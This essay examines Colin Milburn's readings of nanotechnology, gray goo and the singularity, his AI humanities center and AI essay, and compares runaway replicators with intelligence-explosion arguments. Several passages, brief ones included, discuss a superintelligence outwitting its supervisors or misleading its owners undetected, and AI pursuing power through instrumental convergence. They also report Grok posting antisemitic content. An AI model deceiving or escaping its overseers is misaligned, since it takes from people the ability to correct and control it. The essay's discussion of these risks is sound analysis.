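# Colin Milburn's readings of nanotechnology and the singularity, and what they imply for AI risk narratives

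## Milburn's reading of nanotechnology, gray goo and the singularity

Colin Milburn is a scholar of literature and science who holds the Gary Snyder Chair in Science and the Humanities at UC Davis. In a 2002 article and his book *Nanovision* (2008), he argued that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, developed in exchange with science fiction, and that its visions of paradise and catastrophe shaped real research.

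Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology is materials science, such as silver particles that keep bacteria out of socks and carbon nanotubes that stiffen tennis rackets. Milburn is more interested in the larger promise behind such products, especially molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986) to build things atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The central device is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could build both other things and copies of itself. A single assembler could make nothing anyone would notice, but if the assemblers kept copying themselves, after a few dozen doublings there would be enough of them to build objects that a person can pick up.

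Gray goo is the scenario in which the doubling does not stop. Self-copying nanomachines escape control and consume the living world as raw material; the science writer Philip Ball, in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction*, cites an estimate of three or four hours for the entire biosphere. The machines need be neither intelligent nor hostile. (Drexler later played the danger down, though he still held, in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, that physical law does not forbid it.)

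The singularity is a supposed point at which technology changes so fast that nobody can foresee anything beyond it. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea its best-known form at a NASA symposium in 1993. He expected the singularity to come from superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In Milburn's book, the singularity comes mainly from control over atoms.

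### Nanowriting and "science (fiction)"

The 2002 article, "Nanotechnology in the Age of Posthuman Engineering: Science Fiction as Science", starts from Milburn's observation that scientists who report a modest result at the nanoscale tend to present it as progress towards the field's full potential, with more steps still to go. He calls popular and professional writing that does this "nanowriting". In a passage reproduced in Vector's *Reading List*, a review from the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association, he describes how nanowriters fit each experiment into a story that ends with a technology that turns garbage into gourmet meals and sends invisible surgeons through the bloodstream. They treat this technology as "already inevitable".

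Officials as well as enthusiasts wrote this way. Milburn (2008), in *Atoms and Avatars*, quotes Mihail Roco, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation who helped design the country's national nanotechnology program. Roco said the field was still in a formative phase and had "astonishing potential". On this view, products such as wrinkle-free trousers are a first sign of a new industrial revolution.

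Other scientists objected to calling a technology inevitable when nobody has built it. Raulerson (2011) notes in *A Poke in the Eye with a Sharp Spike* that several of their complaints appear in Milburn's book. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, thought the promised nanomachines were more likely to appear in *Star Trek* than in a laboratory. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, urged nanotechnologists to get away from "the giggle factor". The nanowriters responded by disparaging science fiction. One enthusiast whom Milburn quotes declared that the real thing "has sci-fi beat six ways to Sunday". Milburn claims that nanotechnology won its professional standing because its advocates attacked science fiction while speculating as freely as any novelist.

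Milburn next argues, more contentiously, that nanowriting is science fiction. By his definition, science fiction writers assume some break with present-day science that transforms the world, and nanowriters do the same when they assume a working nanomachine. He does not conclude that nanotechnology is bogus. In his view, science and science fiction influence each other, and the question of which came first has no answer. He draws on the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who held that in a media-saturated culture the copy comes before the thing it is supposed to copy. Milburn finds neither "science" nor "science fiction" adequate as a label, so he proposes a hybrid, "science (fiction)". When the article became the first chapter of *Nanovision*, he reversed its subtitle to "Science as Science Fiction".

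The argument depends mostly on its definition, which would include any serious forecast of a world-changing invention, sound or unsound. A reader therefore learns little about a forecast from knowing that it fits the definition.

Milburn's main example is Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which he calls "a veritable checklist of science fiction clichés" in a line that Raulerson quotes. Milburn means the book's method as well as its content. Drexler assumes a device that does not exist and works out the world that would follow, as many science fiction writers do when writing a novel. Raulerson adds that Drexler did this without acknowledging it. The book's 1986 foreword complicates that charge, because in it the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky openly linked technological forecasting to science fiction. He remarked that the most successful forecasters of technology had been science fiction writers,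 and named six of them, from Jules Verne to Arthur C. Clarke. Minsky also called Drexler's thinking "technically sound", and the book's resemblance to science fiction does not settle whether he was right.

Milburn traces science fiction's influence on nanotechnology back further, to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", which nanotechnologists often cite as the start of their field. He suggests that the talk owes something to Robert Heinlein's story "Waldo" (1942), whose hero works with sets of mechanical hands, each smaller than the last, down to hands fine enough for surgery on nerves. Even Drexler's own organization, the Foresight Institute, takes the connection seriously. Its *Feynman's path to nanotech part 2* quotes Heinlein's description at length, while pointing out that it is "an idea, not a detailed plan of any kind". Milburn is also tempted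 to trace nanotechnology's air of magic through Heinlein's friend Jack Parsons, a rocket engineer and occultist. The physicist Richard Jones retold that story in *Feynman, Waldo and the Wickedest Man in the World* and was "not sure what it signifies, if anything". His doubt seems reasonable.

### The microscope and nanovision

The book adds the scanning tunneling microscope to the argument. IBM researchers invented this instrument in 1981. It has a metal needle that ideally ends in a single atom. The operator brings the needle to within about a nanometer of a surface and applies a small voltage, which makes electrons cross the gap by quantum tunneling. Because the current drops steeply with distance, a computer can turn changes in the current into a relief map of the atoms below. The operator can also move the needle closer and drag atoms across the surface. In 1989 IBM physicists used the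 microscope to spell "IBM" in 35 xenon atoms, then imaged the result with the same needle.

Milburn uses the term "nanovision" for a way of seeing in which nanotechnologists imagine a break with the present and work toward it. He describes it as "fabricating barriers only to tunnel through them", a pun on the scanning tunneling microscope (quoted in Jennifer Tomomitsu's review of *Nanovision* in *Science as Culture*). Researchers using the microscope look at the small world and make it at the same time. Milburn thinks people who write about nanotechnology do something similar with the future, because in describing it they recruit the people and money to build it.

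The analogy has a flaw, at least as reviewers report it. Raulerson describes altering the sample as a primary function of the microscope, but in ordinary use it isn't, and a microscopist can look at atoms without moving them. The reviewer for Times Higher Education, a laboratory scientist who disliked the book intensely, correctly says that researchers first used the tip to image atoms and only later found out how to move them. These facts about the microscope don't settle whether anyone can publicize a future without nudging the world toward it.

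### A future both certain and indescribable

Milburn's introduction, "The Singularity of Nanovision", contains his most directly relevant claim for AI. He argues that people who think about nanotechnology create the singularity themselves, as a limit within their own thinking. In a passage on page 12 that Raulerson quotes, Milburn describes the technology's potential as so compelling that its future is "already inevitable", and so vast that this future is "equally uncertain and indeterminate".

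Both halves of the argument start from the premise that control over atoms would give almost unlimited power. Competing companies and governments would pursue such power, so the future it brings is certain to arrive. The same power could produce nearly anything, so nobody can describe that future. Vinge spoke of an opaque wall across the future. In Milburn's account, nanotechnologists create this barrier themselves and then promise to get past it.

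This is not a contradiction, since a farmer can be sure that the river will flood without knowing what will still be standing afterward. But the combination is hard to argue with, because a skeptic can't check a prediction that has no content. Raulerson calls the reasoning a tautology because believers assume that progress must continue, derive the singularity from that assumption, and then treat the singularity as the purpose of progress.

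AI enters the book at this point, through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Milburn quotes on page 4 as defining the singularity as "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil linked AI with nanotechnology, expecting machines to match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and intelligent nanorobots to spread through human bodies and brains. Milburn's formula fits Kurzweil less well than it fits Vinge, because Kurzweil gave a date and described much of what would follow the singularity, from much longer lives to virtual reality for every sense. In a talk that appears as Edge's *The Singularity*, he answered the objection that nobody knows how to write the software for a mind by pointing to exponential growth in brain scanning. That may be a poor argument, but it concerns a measurable trend. None of the four chapters that follow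 in *Nanovision* is about machine intelligence.

### The horrors of goo

The third chapter, "The Horrors of Goo: Molecular Abjection and the Domestication of Nanotechnology", is about catastrophe.

Abjection is a term from psychoanalytic theory, popularized by the critic Julia Kristeva. It covers the disgust people feel at things that blur the edge of the body, such as blood, vomit or a corpse, and the effort to push those things away. Goo is a pure case because it would not only kill people but also take them apart and leave the pieces indistinguishable from everything else. Milburn sees in it "the fundamental dissolution of the human subject as contained within its skin" (p. 120, quoted in Tomomitsu). Goo is also an embarrassment to nanotechnologists in particular, because they promise control over every atom and goo would result from losing control of the same machines.

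Domestication is the taming that follows. In Milburn's reading, writers who want nanotechnology to look respectable present it as a "hard" science and keep the "soft" threat of goo at a distance. His example is *Nanotechnology and Homeland Security* (2004), in which Mark and Daniel Ratner offer nanotechnology as protection against terrorism, earthquakes, toxic spills and hidden pollution. In this account, the danger now comes from a chaotic world, and the technology that people feared is their defense against it.

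Milburn turns to fiction for the horror of gray goo. In Ian McDonald's *Evolution's Shore* (1995), goo from another planet devours parts of Africa. In this chapter and the next, he also discusses Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), in which engineered cells absorb the people they live in, Wil McCarthy's *Bloom* (1998), Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002) and the *Terminator* films. The threats in these works differ. Crichton's swarm hunts people and the machines in *Terminator* wage war on them, whereas Drexler's runaway assemblers would only keep copying themselves. Even the publisher's summary of Milburn's book describes gray goo as nanobots that "rise up in rebellion". Someone who knew the idea only from such stories would worry about the machines' intentions, although the assemblers in the original scenario have none.

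The last chapter is also about the body, which nanomachines in "splatterpunk" novels tear open and rebuild. Milburn ends it by recommending love, meaning a willingness to open oneself to the machines instead of resisting them. Tomomitsu objects that people were never sealed off from their tools.

*Atoms and Avatars* shows most clearly how a disaster that has never happened can still affect people. In it, Milburn writes about Second Life, an online world whose users build everything in it from small graphic blocks. On November 19, 2006, someone released gold rings, copied from the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, that multiplied whenever a user touched them. They spread to all of the more than 2,700 servers run by Linden Lab, the company behind Second Life. Linden Lab locked out everyone except its own staff and reopened in under an hour. It already called such attacks "grey goo" and had written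 a "grey goo fence" into its software to stop them. Some users laughed, more were furious, and some lost real money in failed transactions. Milburn concludes that even residents who had never heard of gray goo "now know what it feels like". He notes that most nanoscientists had by then publicly rejected the gray goo scenario, but talk of it kept spreading.

The episode is good evidence that the story outlived its technical credibility. It is weaker evidence of what people learned about nanotechnology, because they experienced a server outage, which feels much the same whatever it is called.

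*Mondo Nano* (2015) is mainly about play. Milburn argues that scientists and gamers try out a technology by playing with it before it exists, and that the same games can draw them into what he calls the military-entertainment complex. James Tobias, who reviewed the book in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, admired how seriously it takes play but found much of the argument hard to follow.

### Two objections

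In Milburn's 2002 article, Gary Stix, a staff writer at *Scientific American*, appears to complain that nanowriting is a "subgenre of science fiction" and damages the field's legitimacy. Vector's reviewer looked up the source. In the passage containing the phrase, Stix has just mentioned the science fiction that Drexler inspired. He then suggests that books about Drexler's nanotechnology, taken as a subgenre of science fiction, might draw teenagers into science as *Star Trek* does. The phrase is close to a compliment and most likely refers to novels, but Milburn attached it to a complaint about nonfiction. The mistake matters because his whole argument depends on the difference between fiction about nanotechnology and nanotechnology writing that amounts to fiction. Raulerson's notes show the same reading on page 23 of Milburn's book, published six years later.

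Little else depends on this point, though. The reviewer grants that Stix thought inflated rhetoric was hiding the real field. Stix also contrasted the books with "a literal prediction of the future", which slightly supports Milburn, since few people mistake a novel for a prediction. Whitesides and Block made the accusation independently of Stix.

The reviewer's more serious objection is that Milburn confuses how nanotechnologists present their field with what they do in it. The reviewer says he analyzes general commentary as if it represented the research, and never analyzes a science fiction story in the same way for comparison. The reviewer adds that nanotechnologists were attacking the claim that their own work was science fiction, not science fiction itself. Tomomitsu, who liked the book, also wanted cases from actual research. The scientist in Times Higher Education complained that Milburn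 sets Nobel laureates beside journalists and hardly tries to judge whether any of them is right.

Milburn's best answer is his argument on page 49 that nanotechnology owed its financial success less to its "real accomplishments" than to its dream of the future. If he is right, the way the field is presented helps decide which experiments take place, so presentation is hard to separate from practice. Roco is a good example, since he wrote in the visionary style and also helped set up a national research program. Milburn later turned to laboratory work in a 2010 article, "Modifiable Futures: Science Fiction at the Bench", which Near Future Laboratory's *The Future is a Mod* recommends for its account of how science, fiction and the future mix.

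All this supports a smaller claim than the 2002 article makes. Visions probably steer research money, and a historian could test that against budgets and grant proposals. But that would not make a chemist's review article the same kind of thing as a Heinlein story. In a companion post, Vector's *Reading List* recommended skipping Milburn and reading José López, who argues only that nanotechnology texts borrow some of science fiction's narrative techniques.

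Joshua Raulerson accepts most of Milburn's argument but objects to its conclusion. He argues that if science and science fiction feed each other in a single loop, no one is left outside it to judge it. Novelists become suppliers of ideas to engineers, and critics who adopt nanovision, including Milburn, see things the same way the nanowriters do. Raulerson would keep some external frame of reference, if only "to keep Singularity discourse honest".

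Raulerson partly answers this objection himself, since he allows that *Nanovision* attempts such judgment and that the attempt is worth making. It also seems doubtful that criticism needs an outside standpoint. *Vector*'s reviewer caught Milburn's mistake by reading *Scientific American*, which anyone inside the loop can do. Milburn himself gives the example of Gazira Babeli, an artist who released gray goo in Second Life to make its residents think about what they took for granted there. But a critic working from inside still needs a way to tell sound forecasts from unsound ones. For assemblers, that requires chemistry and engineering, which Milburn leaves to others.

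## What Milburn has written about AI

Milburn has written far less about AI than about nanotechnology. He appears to have published nothing on superintelligence, the risk of human extinction from AI, or alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. None of the titles in the selected publications on his faculty page, UC Davis' *Colin Milburn*, concerns these subjects. The page lists a 2022 chapter, "In the Loop: Reordering Human–Technology Relations", from a collection on science fiction edited by Glyn Morgan and Charlotte Grievson. Its title could refer to how much control people keep over automated systems, or to many other subjects. This record doesn't show whether Milburn believes in AI catastrophe or is skeptical of it.

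Milburn's known work on AI consists mainly of a research center he directs and an essay about universities he wrote with Rita Raley. An older article, about a physicist who wanted humanity to plan its distant future, bears on AI indirectly. *The AI Paradigm* (2024), a conference program from the University of California Humanities Research Institute (UCHRI), lists his talk on what Chuck Tingle, a pseudonymous author of comic erotica, can teach people about generative AI. He also co-wrote a 2025 technical paper on modeling how conflicts de-escalate in Shakespeare.

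### The center at UC Davis

The Center for Artificial Intelligence and Experimental Futures (CAIEF) at UC Davis began with a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency. In August 2024 NEH announced grants for five humanities centers on AI, including $499,717 for the Davis center, with Milburn as project director (NEH, 2024). The center planned six collaborative projects, three public workshops, a conference and an online handbook on civil rights and the democratization of AI. The grant covered three years, and UC Davis added matching funds and expected to open the center that October (UC Davis, 2024). The center involves 26 faculty members from letters and science, engineering and law, according to UC Davis' *CAIEF Center announcement*.

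The center is still running, but the status of its grant is unclear. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists the grant at $437,833 for the three years to January 2028. It reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, terminated the grant in July 2025, but also marks it as "ongoing".

NEH had sent termination letters to most of its grant recipients that April, and the courts have since largely sided with the recipients. In June 2025, a court ordered NEH and two other agencies to reinstate University of California grants they had ended without a grant-specific reason, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California colleges lost millions in humanities purge. Their projects might not recover* (2025). An appeals court upheld only part of that order in May 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional*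 (2026) reported. In September, NEH agreed not to terminate the grants at issue again, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Thakur v. Trump*. None of this establishes that the Davis grant is among those grants. The center's website still credits NEH, and CAIEF lists events in October and November 2026 and a publication dated November 17.

CAIEF's *Research Overview*, which explains the center's purpose, describes AI technologies as "wrapped in futuristic narratives and promises born from science fiction". The page is unsigned, so its claims are the center's and not Milburn's own, though they resemble his. The center describes a "powerful feedback loop" in which people's ideas about the future affect the decisions they make about AI now, and those decisions influence how AI develops. *Nanovision* made much the same argument about assemblers and research money. To take an example that is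 not the center's, investors who expect machines to take over office work would fund companies that promise it. Those companies would hire engineers to build it, and their first products would make the expectation look sensible to the next investors.

The center also complains that current ways of imagining AI seem stuck between opposites, such as promise and peril or utopia and apocalypse. It asks how people could imagine something else. This leaves open whether either extreme is likely.

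The dangers the center lists are more immediate: a flood of disinformation and deepfakes, violations of privacy and security, algorithmic discrimination, and new forms of high-tech warfare. Loss of control over an AI system is not on the list. The center connects these dangers with wider access to AI tools, although it otherwise favors such access. Wider access allows more people to misuse powerful tools, so public oversight, the other half of what the center means by democratization, matters a great deal.

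As a remedy, the center invites members of the public and other affected groups to workshops where they work through possible futures and try out ways of governing AI. It also wants people to have real control over how AI systems use their data. Finn Brunton coordinates a strand of this work on cultural imaginaries, the shared beliefs, feelings and stories that shape what people expect of the future. CAIEF's *Research Node 1* objects that the prevailing imaginaries of AI often leave the future to "elite entrepreneurs". Brunton's group is making video games that contain experimental AI models, so that players can explore different futures and criticize them.

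This is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but it helps less in judging how dangerous a particular system is. Citizens can say what risks they would accept, though they would need engineers to tell them how large the risks are.

### Universities and "appropriation machines"

Milburn's fullest signed statement about AI is *Inappropriate AI*, written with Raley and published in December 2025 in a series that grew out of the University of California conference. The essay starts from the word "appropriate", which universities use constantly in their AI policies. The University of California's 2021 principles put "appropriateness" first, and Michigan, Massachusetts and Caltech have issued guidance on "appropriate" use. The word comes from a Latin verb meaning to make something one's own. Milburn and Raley argue that a university that promises appropriate use is claiming to have tamed AI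 and brought it under its own rules, when the university has really become a customer. Their example is California State University, which in February 2025 announced licenses for AI tools for all its students, faculty and staff.

The essay then applies the word to the technology, calling generative AI systems "appropriation machines" because their developers depend on material that other people made, from novels and news reports to museum images and protein structures. The systems find patterns in this material and recombine them. Milburn and Raley grant that the results are sometimes new and creative, and that the taking is not always illegal, since some of the material belongs to nobody and some of the use may be fair use.

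They support the charge mainly with lawsuits. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge indicated in June 2025 that training a model on books could be fair use if the company had obtained the books legally. Anthropic had downloaded many of them from pirate libraries, and that September it agreed to pay $1.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Meta had taken millions of books and articles from one of the same libraries, Library Genesis. When novelists sued Meta, the judge ruled for the company because they had not shown enough harm to their sales, but he warned that training without permission would often be illegal. Library Genesis matters to the essay because most of what it holds is academic work.

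Universities therefore help create AI in several ways and then buy the finished product at a premium. They carried out much of the founding research, largely with public money, and they train the people AI companies hire. Their scholars also wrote much of the material that lets chatbots give reliable answers. Academic publishers have long treated universities similarly, taking their research for nothing and selling it back through expensive subscriptions.

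The essay rejects better contracts as a solution because a fairer license would still treat knowledge as a commodity and the university as a supplier. Milburn and Raley want universities to embrace "inappropriate AI", which means accepting that nothing in these systems properly belongs to AI, so others may take back and reuse whatever the systems have gathered. They call for "new models of reciprocity" and collective ownership, but they don't describe any such model or say which contracts a university should cancel and what should replace them.

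The essay also relies too heavily on its pun on "appropriate." When Caltech writes about appropriate use, it means suitable use, and the word's Latin root does not make this a claim of ownership. The economic complaint does not depend on the pun. The essay also does not call for abandoning the technology. Fisher remarks in *Introduction*, the editor's preface to the series, that none of the contributors rejects AI out of hand.

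### Grok and the fantasy of "truth-seeking" AI

The essay's most interesting example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In early July 2025, Grok posted an antisemitic tirade praising Hitler on the social network X. xAI removed what it called "inappropriate posts". It said that a recent change had made the chatbot susceptible to extremist material and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

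Milburn and Raley think this excuse fits a pattern in which the makers of an AI system credit the system for its successes but blame the data or the users for its failures. Yet the company chose the sources, and the model could not exist without data. By treating each failure as foreign to the system, the company can remove it without reducing the system's authority.

The essay is imprecise about what went wrong, citing training data in one sentence and a code update in the next. Bad training data can have lasting effects on a model, whereas engineers can reverse a bad update to the software around it. But xAI was responsible for the update too, so the point about responsibility holds either way.

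Milburn and Raley then discuss Musk's statement that xAI is building "maximally truth-seeking" AI. They call this a fantasy of a model with an "inevitable telos", an end toward which it develops, in this case the totality of knowledge. If AI is bound to get there, an outburst like Grok's is only a flaw to remove, and nobody needs to ask whether the project was heading toward truth at all. A note refers readers to Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), among other works, on the religious assumptions in talk about AI.

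In this passage Milburn comes closest to applying his nanotechnology argument to AI. He and Raley object to a company that treats perfect knowledge as bound to arrive, as the nanowriters treated the assembler. But they have a different worry, that people will trust the machine as an oracle, and they do not ask what a very capable machine might do. Their reply to Musk, that a model is nothing without its data, does not answer that question either, since students also depend on textbooks and some still discover things the textbooks do not contain.

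### Gerald Feinberg and the governance of futurity

Milburn had already written about how people should choose the long-term future, though not with AI in mind. In *Ahead of Time*, Milburn (2019) tells the story of Gerald Feinberg, a Columbia University physicist who in 1967 named hypothetical faster-than-light particles "tachyons". Feinberg said he began thinking about them after reading "Beep", a 1954 story by James Blish. By 1970 he conceded that tachyons probably did not exist, but he thought physicists would learn something by finding out why. Milburn compares tachyons with quarks, which the physicist Murray Gell-Mann also introduced as possible fictions and which experiments later confirmed.

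In "Beep", people own a device that receives every message anyone will ever send with it, including those from the distant future. A government agency, the Service, listens in. Its officers believe that the future is fixed, but they don't dare rely on this, so they work hard to make each event happen on schedule. They call themselves the "Event Police". One character hears that she is going to marry a certain man and starts persuading herself that she loves him.

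Milburn uses the Event Police to interpret *The Prometheus Project*, a plan that Feinberg published in 1968. Feinberg thought that technology was forcing humanity into "world-shaking decisions" with irreversible effects, citing nuclear technology and the effects of pollution on the climate as examples. He wanted people all over the world to debate possible futures and choose long-range goals together, partly to avoid catastrophe. They would have to ask whether people alive today have the right, or even the ability, to bind later generations to their own purposes. Feinberg recommended science fiction as a source of possible goals and a guide to their unexpected consequences.

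He was most interested in the goal of changing human beings themselves. He argued that people plan badly for the distant future because their lives are short and they cannot see far beyond their own time. Longer lives would help, and so might new kinds of minds, perhaps even a shared consciousness. He added that such a change would be hard to undo, because the new people would probably not want to become like us again.

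Milburn concludes that Feinberg's project settles in advance the question it was meant to open for debate. In his view, if human limits prevent good planning, anyone serious about planning must want to remove them, so re-engineering humanity becomes "already inevitable". This goes too far, because people could hold the debate, notice how little they can foresee, and decide to be cautious. Feinberg himself accepted that others might disagree with him about changing human nature. Milburn's point that preparing for an outcome can help bring it about is easier to defend. Feinberg wanted people to begin designing a society for shared consciousness centuries before anyone had it, and a society built for that purpose would have good reason to develop it.

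The article mentions intelligent machines only by listing two books, the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, among works about speeding up human evolution. It gives nanotechnology more attention because Feinberg joined the board of advisors of Drexler's Foresight Institute in the late 1980s. He worried that society had started preparing for nanotechnology too late, and said in 1990, "We've already lost more time than we can afford."

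Milburn does not apply any of this to AI, but his reading of Feinberg suggests a problem for the kind of public workshop his center now runs. The organizers choose which futures the participants discuss, and that choice can favor some outcomes before the discussion starts. For example, if a government asked its citizens how they would like to live alongside superintelligence, it would already have assumed that somebody should build it. The citizens would need to be free to answer that nobody should build it.

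## How gray goo and superintelligence scenarios compare, and who worked on both

Some of the same people have worried about both gray goo and runaway AI, which makes the two worth comparing, although Milburn has not done so. In both scenarios, something multiplies or improves itself, passes a point after which nobody can stop it, and uses up the living world without malice.

### Copying and redesigning

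The gray goo scenario begins with a calculation in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint in their technical survey, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Drexler imagined an assembler with robot arms, a tape of instructions and a simple computer. He estimated that its parts would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and raised the figure to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the assembler would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide. The copies would also replicate, so the population would double every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, which would turn one assembler into about 68.7 billion (2³⁶).

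If the atoms are mostly carbon, those machines together weigh one to two milligrams. After about eight more hours of doubling, they weigh a ton.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on the last doubling taking no longer than the first. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and he pointed out that the bottle would run dry. For gray goo, the machine has to keep up its pace outside the bottle, using leaves, wood and soil as raw material. Retellings soon dropped this condition. In 1987, Compute!, a magazine for home-computer owners, repeated the figure of 68 billion but had the replicators build their copies from "air or mud".

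The corresponding argument about AI is two decades older. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could do the same again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

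Good's argument needs a stronger premise than Drexler's. A copied assembler is the same as the original, so the next copy is no harder to make while the materials last. A redesigned mind has to be better than the one before it, and Good's definition doesn't specify how much better or how long the redesign takes, so a machine can fit the definition without causing an explosion. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the machine can complete any number of redesigns within two years. If each takes twice as long instead, because the easy improvements come first, it completes only three in the first ten years.

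Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist best known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, opened a long 2013 paper with Good's paragraph. He framed the issue as the growth a mind gets from "cognitive reinvestment", or using its intelligence to become more intelligent, and called it an open problem.

### Control, indifference and atoms

People would lose control of gray goo when the machines spread faster than anyone can clean them up, and of a superintelligence when it can outwit its supervisors, which could happen while there is still only one copy in one building. People could use satellites to look for the heat of spreading goo, but a computer that has started to mislead its owners gives off no such signal.

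Neither gray goo nor a superintelligence has to be malicious to be dangerous. Drexler remarked that all-conquering replicators might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". That line, which Konstantinou quotes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, his review of Yudkowsky's latest book, would describe gray goo equally well.

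The reasons for taking the atoms differ, though. Gray goo by definition consumes living things, which contain the carbon and energy it needs. An AI needs a motive, which Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares explain through "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and with nobody able to interfere. Konstantinou, a literary scholar, answers that his desire to cross the street does not compel him to conquer the city, even if conquest would make crossing slightly easier. He suspects them of modeling the AI on a rapacious Silicon Valley billionaire.

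His reply works well against an AI that has modest aims and stops once it has met them, but less well against one with an open-ended aim, such as making as much money as possible. How well it works therefore depends largely on which aims training produces, and reasoning about goals in general can't settle that.

### Joy's essay and the case against gray goo

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the two fears together for a wide audience in April 2000. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired*, he discussed Kurzweil and Moravec on intelligent robots alongside Drexler on assemblers. He grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all of them could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb, he wrote, goes off only once. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, which he called relinquishment. He linked the fields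 through copying more than intelligence, so his robots have more in common with Drexler's replicators than with Good's machine.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, cited the essay as a reason to calculate the danger carefully. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He found that if copying speed were the only limit, a machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could turn the biosphere into more machines in about two hours. But rebuilding living matter gives off heat, which he estimated at about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of new machine. If the process took only hours, the ground would get hot enough to burn the plants before the machines could eat them. The machines would have to take about 20 months to keep the warming to about 4°C, near the level that climate scientists would notice at once. Freitas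 also thought that nobody was likely to build such a machine by accident, because it would have to digest every kind of living thing.

The German newspaper publisher Frank Schirrmacher reported in Edge that the officials responsible for President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative had already seen the paper. Freitas and Merkle later argued that relinquishment would make the world more dangerous because it would not stop the research and would mainly slow the people working on defenses.

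Freitas's "gray dust" case is less comforting than his conclusion. It involves airborne replicators that build themselves from the elements in air and run on sunlight. In just under two days, a single machine would multiply to 1 percent of the density needed to blot out the sun. The dust would reach full density about three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would catch it far sooner. As a defense, he proposed a fleet of nanorobots that would drag a fine net down through the whole atmosphere.

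Freitas thanked Yudkowsky for comments on drafts, but Yudkowsky was unconvinced. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed another member Hal Finney's complaint that the defenders would need far more advanced technology than the goo. He also objected to Freitas's assumption that a single radiation strike disables a machine, which meant that each speck of dust needed a thick shield, making it larger and slower to copy. That assumption is cautious for proving that nanomachines can work, but it can understate how fast they could spread. Yudkowsky was right, and the weakness affects the dust calculation much more than the heat limit.

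Other critics doubted that assemblers could exist at all. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that an assembler's mechanical fingers would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms. In an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which rules out much of what Drexler wanted to build, and accused Drexler of frightening children. Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, but Smalley's request for the actual chemistry was fair, and Drexler's general comparison to enzymes did not provide it.

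The following year, *The future of nanotechnology*, a physicist's assessment in Physics World, granted that Drexler's rigid machines probably broke no physical law but rated them the least likely route to success. At the nanoscale, surrounding molecules jostle every part and surfaces stick together. Both effects help living cells work but would hinder tiny gears. On this view, gray goo would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life that has evolved for billions of years.

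Drexler anticipated the point about evolution in 1986, when he observed that jets outfly falcons. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because a jet is faster than a falcon but needs a refinery and an airport, and cannot reproduce. Gray goo would have to beat living things at feeding and reproducing in the wild, which evolution has been improving all along.

Drexler himself gave up the free-living replicator for engineering reasons. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular nanotechnology does not need it. Freitas and Merkle list five abilities that gray goo would have to combine: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own instructions, digesting raw material and building copies. A factory only has to build, because people can feed it purified chemicals and send it instructions. In Times Higher Education, Drexler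 compared the new design to an office printer, a heavy box that stays where somebody puts it. He thought nobody had an incentive to do the difficult work of turning it into goo. He also regretted the catchy name and said that the chief danger lay in what people would choose to do with the technology. His point about incentives makes a laboratory accident much less plausible, but it does not rule out someone building goo as a weapon.

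### Where the two technologies stand

As of 2026, nobody has built an assembler or a desktop molecular factory. Researchers can move single atoms and fold DNA into small moving devices, but no artificial nanomachine copies itself from raw materials. In 1986 Drexler called assemblers "almost inevitable" and expected the resulting changes within "ten to fifty years", a period that ends in 2036.

Researchers have made great progress on one step of Drexler's route. He expected engineers to start by designing proteins, and he admitted that the best programs of the time could not predict how a long protein folds. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them.

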